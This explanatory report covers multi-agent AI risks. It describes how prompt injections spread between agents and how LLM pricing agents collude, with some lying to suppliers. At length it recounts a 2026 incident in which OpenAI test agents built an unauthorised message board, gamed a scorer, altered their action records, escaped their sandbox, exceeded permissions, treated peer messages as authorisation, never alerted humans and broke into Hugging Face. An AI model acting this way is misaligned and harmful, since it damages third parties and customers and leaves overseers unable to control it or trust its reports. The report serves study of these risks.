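A prompt injection spreads itself if it leads the agent to include the planted text in what it sends to others. The same rule applies, with k as the number of agents it reaches and q as the chance that each follows the text. An instruction to forward the message raises k, because the agent may send it to every contact instead of only those that need its work. If the text is saved in a shared file or a stored memory, agents can read it again after someone deletes the original message.

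By 2024, researchers had shown that harmful instructions can spread from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image triggered harmful instructions that spread through a network of up to a million agents. The number of rounds this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles every round, reaching a million agents takes about 20 rounds, and reaching two million takes one more. Lee and Tiwari showed that text alone can copy itself between agents in a similar way.

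More recent tests suggest that an injection can spread without instructions to copy itself. Xie and colleagues inserted a false claim as a message and measured how often it corrupted the team's final result. The claim usually failed on its own, but when they presented it as company policy, it succeeded in 85 to 100 percent of tests on five frameworks and 32 to 52 percent on the sixth. The agents spread the claim by quoting and building on one another's work. These were laboratory teams without a person watching, so the results show what such an attack can do, but not how often attackers succeed in practice.

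The damage also depends on what the other agents are allowed to do. Ma and colleagues tested this without any injection, by having an agent ask a specialist agent for information on behalf of someone who was not allowed to see all of it. Restricted information reached that person in 70 of 90 runs. The specialist could have checked what the person was allowed to see, but did not in any run. An attacker who controls an agent with almost no permissions may therefore obtain confidential data by having it ask a more privileged agent.

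## What goes wrong when agents serve different interests?

When agents work for different people, each can do exactly what its own principal wants and still leave all the principals worse off. Suppose two patients each have an agent booking a morning appointment at the same clinic. Each agent can reserve one slot, or reserve five and cancel four once its principal has chosen. The table gives an invented value for each outcome.

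| | B's agent reserves one slot | B's agent reserves five |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent reserves one slot** | A gets £30, B gets £30 | A gets £10, B gets £40 |
| **A's agent reserves five** | A gets £40, B gets £10 | A gets £20, B gets £20 |

If B's agent reserves one slot, A gets £40 if her own agent reserves five and £30 if it reserves one. If B's agent reserves five, she gets £20 if hers reserves five and £10 if it reserves one. Reserving five is better for her in both cases, and the same is true for B. Two loyal agents will therefore both reserve five, and each patient will get £20, although each could have had £30 if both agents had reserved one.

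*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls any such outcome "conflict", meaning that agents with different goals miss an alternative that would help at least one party and hurt none. Aligning each agent with its principal doesn't prevent this, because the principals' own interests conflict. A more loyal agent would only reserve five slots more reliably. The clinic could prevent this outcome by charging £15 for multiple reservations. Reserving five slots would then bring £25 when reserving one would bring £30, or £5 when reserving one would bring £10.

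People may also be tempted to reserve more tables than they need, but phoning each restaurant takes effort. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes. They also describe GovSim, a 2024 test in which groups of agents shared a fishery, a pasture or the right to pollute. Even the best of 15 language models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 percent of cases.

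Agents can also fail to make a deal that would benefit both sides. Suppose a seller would accept anything above £60 for a bicycle, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be £70 or £100. The seller's agent doesn't know which, and has one chance to name a price. Asking £70 guarantees a sale and a gain of £10, while asking £100 gains £40 half the time, an average of £20. An agent loyal to the seller therefore asks £100, and half the time there is no sale, although a price of £65 would have suited both sides. The buyer's agent could say that its limit is £70, but it would have a reason to say so even if the limit were £100. Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable AI may not solve this by default, because the problem comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill.

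### Feedback loops

In spring 2011, someone in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91, according to Eisen's account in Using Data's *$1,730,045.91 (+$3.99 shipping)*. Two booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were using programs to set their prices. Eisen watched the listings and worked out the pattern, which Gizmodo's *How a Book Accidentally Gets Priced at $23 Million* quotes:

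1. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's.
2. Several hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

Each round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, raising them by about 27 percent. When Eisen's laboratory found the book, bordeebook's price would have been about $2.2 million. Ten more rounds would raise it to $23.7 million, which matches the 18 April peak of $23,698,655.93 given in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). The prices stopped climbing when profnath noticed.

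Each pricing rule made some sense by itself. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* explains that profnath wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own a copy and would have had to buy one elsewhere to fill an order. But when the product of the two multipliers is above 1, prices rise without limit. A maximum price in either program would have stopped the increase.

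Feedback loops can do more damage in financial markets, where programs react to one another within fractions of a second. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. That September, a joint report by two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash to a large investor's selling program. The program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts in an already volatile market, and it aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the trading volume and made the first program sell faster. In 2015, US authorities also accused a London trader of contributing to the crash with automated orders that he intended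 to cancel.

### How sellers can collude without an agreement

An AI agent would probably recognise $23 million as an absurd price for a textbook, but a price 20 percent too high is harder to spot. Agents can arrive at such a price without making any arithmetic errors.

Suppose two shops each earn £30 a day if both charge a high price and £20 if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns £40 and its rival earns £10. These are the payoffs from the appointment example, and if the shops set prices only once, both would choose the low price. This time, cooperation between the agents would be collusion, and customers benefit when the agents fail to cooperate.

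But shops set prices repeatedly. Suppose each shop charges the high price until the other undercuts it, then charges the low price for three days. A shop that undercuts gains £10 on the first day and loses £10 on each of the next three, so it ends up £20 worse off. The other shop benefits from punishing because this discourages undercutting and brings the high price back, without either shop having to send a message.

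The result depends on how much a seller cares about the future. Let δ be the value today of a pound earned tomorrow, between 0 and 1. If the punishment lasts for ever, undercutting doesn't pay as long as:

**£10 ≤ £10 × δ / (1 − δ)**

This holds when δ is at least 0.5. A seller that cares only about today's profit has a δ of 0 and always undercuts.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple programs can learn collusive strategies by themselves. The programs used Q-learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error which price works best after each combination of recent prices. Two programs competed in a simulated market without communicating, and ended up earning 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit a monopolist would make compared with competing sellers.

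To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single period. The other responded by cutting its own price, and both usually returned to high prices within five to seven periods. The program that cut its price first ended up worse off in more than 95 percent of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that neither could punish the other, profits fell close to the competitive level. This is good evidence that punishment kept prices high.

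These programs would have been impractical for a firm to use as they were, because with typical settings they took about 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that is eight years, though prices began to rise much earlier.

Language models can keep prices high without being trained to set them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods, in 21 runs with each of two prompts. Each agent saw its own sales and profits, both sellers' recent prices and its own notes from the period before. The prompts told the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, which is the price sellers would reach if each period were the only one. One prompt mentioned that lower prices usually bring more sales. The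 other instead repeated the importance of profit, and it led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding price wars. To test whether these notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war and reran the next period. This raised prices modestly, by about 5 percent of a monopolist's markup.

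### What newer models do

Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that had produced the higher prices. Its average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Prices and profits were both about 22 percent above the competitive level.

A pilot with the newer GPT-6-Luna provides similar evidence. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tried to test whether collusion persists once it has formed, using a market with two sellers. The pilot could not test this because new agents did not price competitively by default.

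Agents can collude without a large model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports tacit collusion between agents running on a model with only 7 billion parameters. The agents' first prices were within five cents of the competitive price, so a high starting point can't explain the collusion.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, examined what happens when sellers differ or when there are more of them. They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 periods, with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They told "patient" agents to value future profits and "impatient" agents to consider only the current period.

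| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one with a larger model than the other | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
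| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when one seller was impatient or couldn't see its rival's prices, as the theory predicts. It persisted when the sellers used models of different sizes, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues compared every price with the same competitive price of $1.47. Since the competitive price normally falls as more sellers enter a market, the last three figures probably understate the effect.

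The information an agent sees may matter more than the model it runs on. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested agents selling identical products in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Agents that set a price every period and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high. Prices fell close to cost when agents saw only a summary of their own results and updated their pricing plan every 25 periods.

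The researchers then changed one feature at a time in a related market. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices the most, while changing the form of the agent's answer made little difference. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than their size. At least 96 percent of the agents' written plans discussed the rival when agents had full histories and could see the rival's prices, compared with at most 6 percent when they had summaries and the prices were hidden.

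The low-price agents also benefited their owners when competing against older pricing programs. They earned 71 to 72 percent of the two sellers' combined profit over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting programs that adapted slowly. Firms may therefore have good reasons unrelated to collusion to adopt AI pricing agents.

Sellers can also collude by dividing up products rather than agreeing on a price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which agents running competing firms did this without exchanging messages, so that each faced less competition.

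### Deals, lies and bias in simulated markets

Agents that can talk to one another sometimes fix prices openly. In *Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, sellers in a simulated auction were told to maximise profit and could use a chat channel. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels. One seller proposed that they all ask for 63 in the next round, with "no undercutting".

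The company Andon Labs tests agents in longer contests. In its Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, as Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another.

In the July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were all buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately charged $2.14. By giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin, it could attract customers from both rivals. In the two-shop example, the same incentive is the £40 a shop earns when it alone undercuts, and an email agreement does not remove it.

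TechFeed reports final balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5 the highest balance, $11,182, but that figure comes from a separate test in which it had no competitors.

Models behave quite differently in these contests. Futurism describes an earlier one in which Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 later competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices.

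Agents can succeed without these tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while its rival lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman was promoting his own company's model, but GPT-5.5 also did not initiate price collusion in the later contest with Fable 5.

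An agent that buys for someone can serve that person badly without any dishonesty. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, in which customers' agents search for businesses, negotiate with the businesses' agents and pay them. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, so a fast reply gave a business a 10 to 30 times greater advantage than a better offer did. If buyers' agents behave this way in real markets, businesses will have more reason to reply quickly than to improve what they sell.

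### Do these results apply to real markets?

Most of the pricing experiments had two sellers, and in Keppo and colleagues' study collusion had almost disappeared with five. The decline was less steep in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, where the programs still earned 56 percent of the extra monopoly profit with four sellers. Many real markets are small. For example, a driver may have only two petrol stations nearby.

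Some of the best real-world evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues, who found that adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two stations, and by 9 percent across all markets with competitors. Keppo and colleagues note that, in the same research, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software. If the algorithms had only predicted demand better, a station that adopted one alone should have benefited too. The pattern therefore points to weaker competition between algorithms, though these were not language-model agents.

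Similar evidence for language models doesn't exist yet because, according to Keppo and colleagues, firms have used them for pricing too recently to produce much public data. Automated pricing is common, and more than a third of sellers in a 2015 sample of Amazon best-sellers already used it. Fish and colleagues report that several large airlines, including Delta, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite research in which markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but firms that were already gaining market power may have been more likely to adopt it.

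Real markets are less orderly than simulated ones because new sellers arrive and managers can overrule a program. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave at random, the programs' share of the extra monopoly profit fell below 60 percent, and punishment became mild enough that undercutting was often profitable. Random changes in demand had less effect in both their study and Fish and colleagues'. The vending contests are even more artificial. According to the profile *Andon Labs*, the instructions in one Arena test included a threat to shut down agents that performed poorly, which may have encouraged ruthless tactics.

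The results also depend heavily on instructions, so no single figure can describe how much AI agents collude. A firm could raise its prices with an innocent change of wording, and a regulator who read the prompt would find nothing suspicious. Mild instructions don't reliably prevent collusion. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685. Keppo and colleagues' agents competed fully only when told to ignore the future altogether, an instruction few firms would want to give.

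Pricing software can also benefit customers. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, cites evidence that it can lower rents in a downturn by making them respond faster to market conditions. AI agents don't always push prices up, as Bichler and colleagues' low-price agents show. The experiments give regulators good reason to watch markets with few sellers and visible prices, but regulators can't use them to work out how much customers are overpaying now.

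### When cooperation is welcome

The strategy that keeps prices high would help the two patients at the clinic. If their agents met every month, each could keep reserving one slot as long as the other did the same, and both patients would get £30 instead of £20. An agent that refused all cooperation with other people's agents would avoid collusion but lose this benefit.

The pricing experiments are also evidence that agents can find arrangements that benefit both principals, even without talking. In one run by Bichler and colleagues, a language-model agent competed with a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every failure to sell. From the third period on, the agent matched the program's price, so they shared the customers and the program kept raising its price. Both reached the highest allowed price in period 21 and split the profits about equally. The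 same ability to recognise and reward a partner's behaviour could help agents share a fishery.

Agents that run on the same model may have another way to cooperate. An agent that expects its counterpart to reason as it does can conclude that both will reserve one slot or both will reserve five, so it reserves one. Hammond and colleagues discuss this argument, which philosophers have debated for decades. It could work even if the agents meet only once. Two sellers could equally use the same reasoning to arrive at the same high price.

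AI could also help people settle disputes by searching for compromises they had missed, monitoring agreements or acting as a mediator. But people may not use it this way, because each side also has a reason to deploy an agent that will win.

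## What happened when 1,200 isolated OpenAI agents began to cooperate in July 2026?

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to message one another. About 700 of them then attacked and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do either. Most evidence on multi-agent risks comes from experiments designed to study them, but this group formed by accident.

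The two fullest accounts appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which came with a longer technical report. In the other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents wrote to one another and in their reasoning. Two of the three researchers are from METR and the third is from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

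About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI calls IM1 and Wijk and colleagues call HPIM. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The first notes

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, and it intended most of them to work alone. It gave them access to Artifactory, a store of software packages on its internal network, so that they could install software. The agents shared one login and could write to the store as well as read from it.

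On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this one and began writing their own.

By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board at about that time. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the board again, but the on-call staff advised that the test run did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy traffic caused Artifactory to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the board or understand what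 the agents' communication meant.

OpenAI staff had therefore seen the behaviour about six weeks before the attack. By then it may also have affected the model, because IM1 was trained while agents could use the first board. When IM1's agents set up a new board within a day of the restart, they may have been repeating something they had learned.

### Tasks that no model had solved

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a particular vulnerability, which the agent has to use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be hacked in the intended way.

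The tasks included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them enough computing budget to run for days. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. OpenAI had also removed safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities: the filters that block hacking, the standing instructions that keep released products within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions. The company's monitoring systems, which checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, did not cover these tests.

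### A check that did not exist

On 8 July an agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed other agents using the same Artifactory, so it asked them for help by creating a folder named with its request. Wijk and colleagues call this agent PHASEONE10841, the handle it used. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The agents worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without hacking anything, which took them four hours according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation*. They could have submitted their flags and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they had obtained them. But some of the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check this. As a result, the agents spent days trying to fool the scorer "for no improvement on evaluation score", as OpenAI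 puts it.

The mistake was hard to correct because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not tell the others that the flag had been enough.

The group tried to replace the target software with easier versions, interfere with the scoring, and alter the records of its own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain small tests in which the record of an action differs from what the agent did. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors, but Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two statements may refer to different logs. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference.

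### How the group organised itself

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big], where "[big]" replaces part of the name that OpenAI had the researchers remove. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes so that it could take over the research.

PHASEONE[big] became a coordinator without anyone appointing it. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 percent of those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Nine of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random had received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. It never controlled the whole group, and its share of assignments fell from about 20 percent on 9 July to 5 percent on 11 July as other coordinators became more active.

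To avoid spoiling one another's work, agents named owners for shared files and posted words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO. In one case, a file the team needed had disappeared and its owner was not answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to that location. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier absence, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules could also be an empty formality. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, received no reply and went ahead.

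Some conventions spread by imitation. As the list of messages grew too long to read easily, two agents separately created personal mailboxes. Nobody wrote to the first one, but agents with the same task began using the second, and others copied it. On 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began to sign important messages cryptographically. At least 19 agents published keys for this purpose, although one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

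The agents also sometimes convinced one another of false claims. Their computers occasionally restarted, and some agents announced patterns in the timing on very little evidence. Other agents quickly disproved one forecast, but another led several agents to rush their plans before a wave of restarts that did not come when predicted.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

Some of the group's experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. PHASEONE[big] had other agents find those with little budget left and urge them to volunteer. One agent agreed to try something that might crash its computer and promised to report back. It never did, and within about ten minutes the others were warning against repeating the test.

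Other volunteers left behind scripts that would send information about the scorer to the board after the volunteers had submitted their answers. One script revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used this information to plan better tests.

Wijk and colleagues describe much of this as altruism towards peers, and some agents did write that an action would help others but not themselves. But many volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the calculated flag. One that still had a very large budget hesitated, then agreed because it reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". The agent that first proposed leaving scripts behind removed its own shortly before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too high.

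A post on the forum LessWrong, *Reward sacrifice generalizes from cooperative multi agent*, suggests that agents learned this behaviour in training that rewarded them as a team. A reader replied that companies usually reward a model for its own answer. The idea is plausible because OpenAI trained IM1 to collaborate, but whether it is right depends on how the company divided rewards among agents that worked together.

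### The attack on Hugging Face

On 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might contain useful information, and asked whether anyone had a login. The next day an agent called 38148c found working credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Early on 11 July it also found a way to make Hugging Face's servers release private data.

Once other agents confirmed that this worked, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent in less than a day. That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on the servers and began to assign other agents to parts of the attack. By 13 July, agents had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, taken credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

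The agents already had the answers to the test, as the investigators pointed out to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, although press accounts often described the attack as an attempt to steal them. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Of the 100, 97 cited getting information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 cited getting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 cited helping their peers. These labels suggest that most agents joined because the attack seemed useful for their own problem, but the researchers did not have time to check the labels closely.

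At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. The investigators think an outside process ended these agents' runs, but they do not know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

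Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's internal network. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access to Artifactory with material that the earlier agents had left there. An alert that day finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

### Doubts, refusals and quarrels

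Agents often recognised that they were doing something they should not. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then went on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that such doubts rarely changed what agents did.

A few agents refused. One decided that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should avoid them. OpenAI quotes others that called the attack unethical and declined to join. It also reports that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

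Other agents took part in the attack but held back from some actions. One could have deleted Hugging Face's machines but left them running, though it kept looking around with credentials it had no right to use. Another wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent or a veto. It obeyed a veto that called the email social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). It recorded that the veto came from 38148C, apparently the same agent that had found the way into Hugging Face.

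Some agents also came into conflict. One complained that another was blocking a shared queue and ignoring requests to pause. Another found that someone had changed its files despite a HOLD, suspected a reckless or malicious peer, and rushed to change them back.

No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another decided that it had no user to notify. At least one agent worried about a leaked key posted a warning on the message board instead. OpenAI had not given the agents an obvious way to report a problem, which partly explains why they didn't. But these agents searched hard for ways around other obstacles, and none looked for a way to reach a person.

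When the agents concealed something, they were mostly trying to get past automated checks. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people, such as a harmless-sounding description attached to a malicious change in Hugging Face's code.

### Why did the agents behave this way?

OpenAI identifies four patterns that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

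Training had encouraged the reward hacking. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the part of the system that held the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings increasingly often during a training run that contributed to IM1.

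OpenAI had also trained IM1 to be persistent, which helps when a task is hard but possible. But if a task has no legitimate solution, an agent that keeps trying eventually has only illegitimate ones left to try. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, its models also turned to outside systems after getting stuck.

The communication is harder to explain. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents, which talk through an official collaboration tool. OpenAI believes this training generalised, so agents looked for ways to collaborate even without the tool. In rare cases during training, an agent left a note somewhere, often as a reminder to itself. Other agents found the note and realised they could use the same place to cooperate. In the training run that OpenAI examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other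 agents, rose sharply.

This trend shows that the behaviour grew during training, but not that the collaboration tool started it. An agent that found a useful answer on the first message board could have earned a higher reward, and so learned to look for message boards, even if it had never used the tool. OpenAI reports that training reinforced the behaviour once it appeared. Comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the tool would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

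OpenAI gives an example of agents adopting one another's goals. An agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but stopped because its user had not authorised that. Another agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although neither agent had the right to permit the attack. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training in collaboration might explain why agents took such messages as instructions. Each message on the board could also reach hundreds of agents at once.

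*The Hugging Face cascade*, another LessWrong post, applies a theory of revolutions in which each agent has a threshold and misbehaves openly once enough others have done so. A group can therefore look well behaved until misbehavior suddenly spreads through it. The jump from 20 to more than 90 percent participation fits this description. But it came just after agents had shown that the attack worked, so many may have responded to that news rather than to one another's example.

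### What needed many agents?

Much of the misbehaviour did not depend on a group.

| What happened | Could one agent have done it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a task | Yes | Agents did this alone in training |
| Breaking into Hugging Face | Probably | One agent found both the credentials and the first way in, although another had asked for them |
| Learning from a test that ended the tester's run | No | Another agent had to be there to receive the result |
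| Continuing research after an agent's budget ran out | Only if it had left notes for itself and could restart | PHASEONE10841 handed its work to a successor |
| Treating a peer's message as permission | No | This takes a second agent |
| Hundreds of agents joining an attack within hours | No | One discovery had to reach all of them |

The biggest effect of communication was that every agent could use what any one of them found. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 0.5 percent chance of finding a way into a system. Without communication, about five of them will get in. If they can communicate, a single success is enough to let in all 1,000, and the chance of at least one success is more than 99 percent.

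The elaborate organisation may not have helped the agents. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination advanced the agents' aims and how much distracted from them. By 13 July the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer, and the damage to Hugging Face was a by-product of that failed project.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. This excluded the final break-in to OpenAI's own network and most of the training in which the behaviour developed. They also agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or planned changes. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the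 report notes this. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models worth about $400,000.

The investigators got better access with each visit. The roughly 285 transcripts they had at first turned out to contain only about 30 percent of the activity related to the attack. They discovered that agents had altered some records only after OpenAI gave them a far more complete set on the third visit. To test how complete this set was, they picked 100 messages at random and, for 93 of them, found the exact action that had sent the message.

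Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so people could read only selected passages. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. They made errors that the researchers missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. The number of messages is therefore more reliable than the findings that depend on Sol's judgement, including the count of 700 attackers and the attackers' motives.

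### OpenAI's response and its critics

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while it works on ExploitGym. This tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI already used for a released product, though the technical report calls the experiments preliminary. Some risk would remain with tens of thousands of agents running, because a single agent that compromises infrastructure may be enough to show the others how to do it through a shared message board.

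OpenAI also says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is believable because the agents discussed their plans openly. But staff had already seen the message board twice and let the tests continue, so an alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

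The company shut down IM1 and restricted access to it. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its report. The company is isolating its sandboxes more strictly and will reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. New exercises will train them to distrust unauthorised instructions and to keep within their permissions during long tasks.

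These changes match the four patterns closely. However, many agents in this incident already knew they were exceeding their permissions and wrote this down before continuing, so teaching models to recognise a limit will not be enough unless they also learn to stop there.

Critics first objected to how little OpenAI had disclosed. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the July statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) covered similar complaints from the industry, and OpenAI responded by promising a technical report. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked for details of the attack and $100 million worth of computing resources to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI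 attack*.

The August reports met many but not all of these demands. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, and that its report has less technical evidence than Hugging Face's. Wijk and colleagues do summarise the prompt, in which OpenAI told agents to use only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail.

The reports explain much less about the people involved, including why responders let the run continue after finding the message board in June. OpenAI writes in its blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but in the technical report only that they "could have". It was still reviewing how its staff had handled those signals when it published both documents.

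## How does the MIT AI Risk Repository classify these risks?

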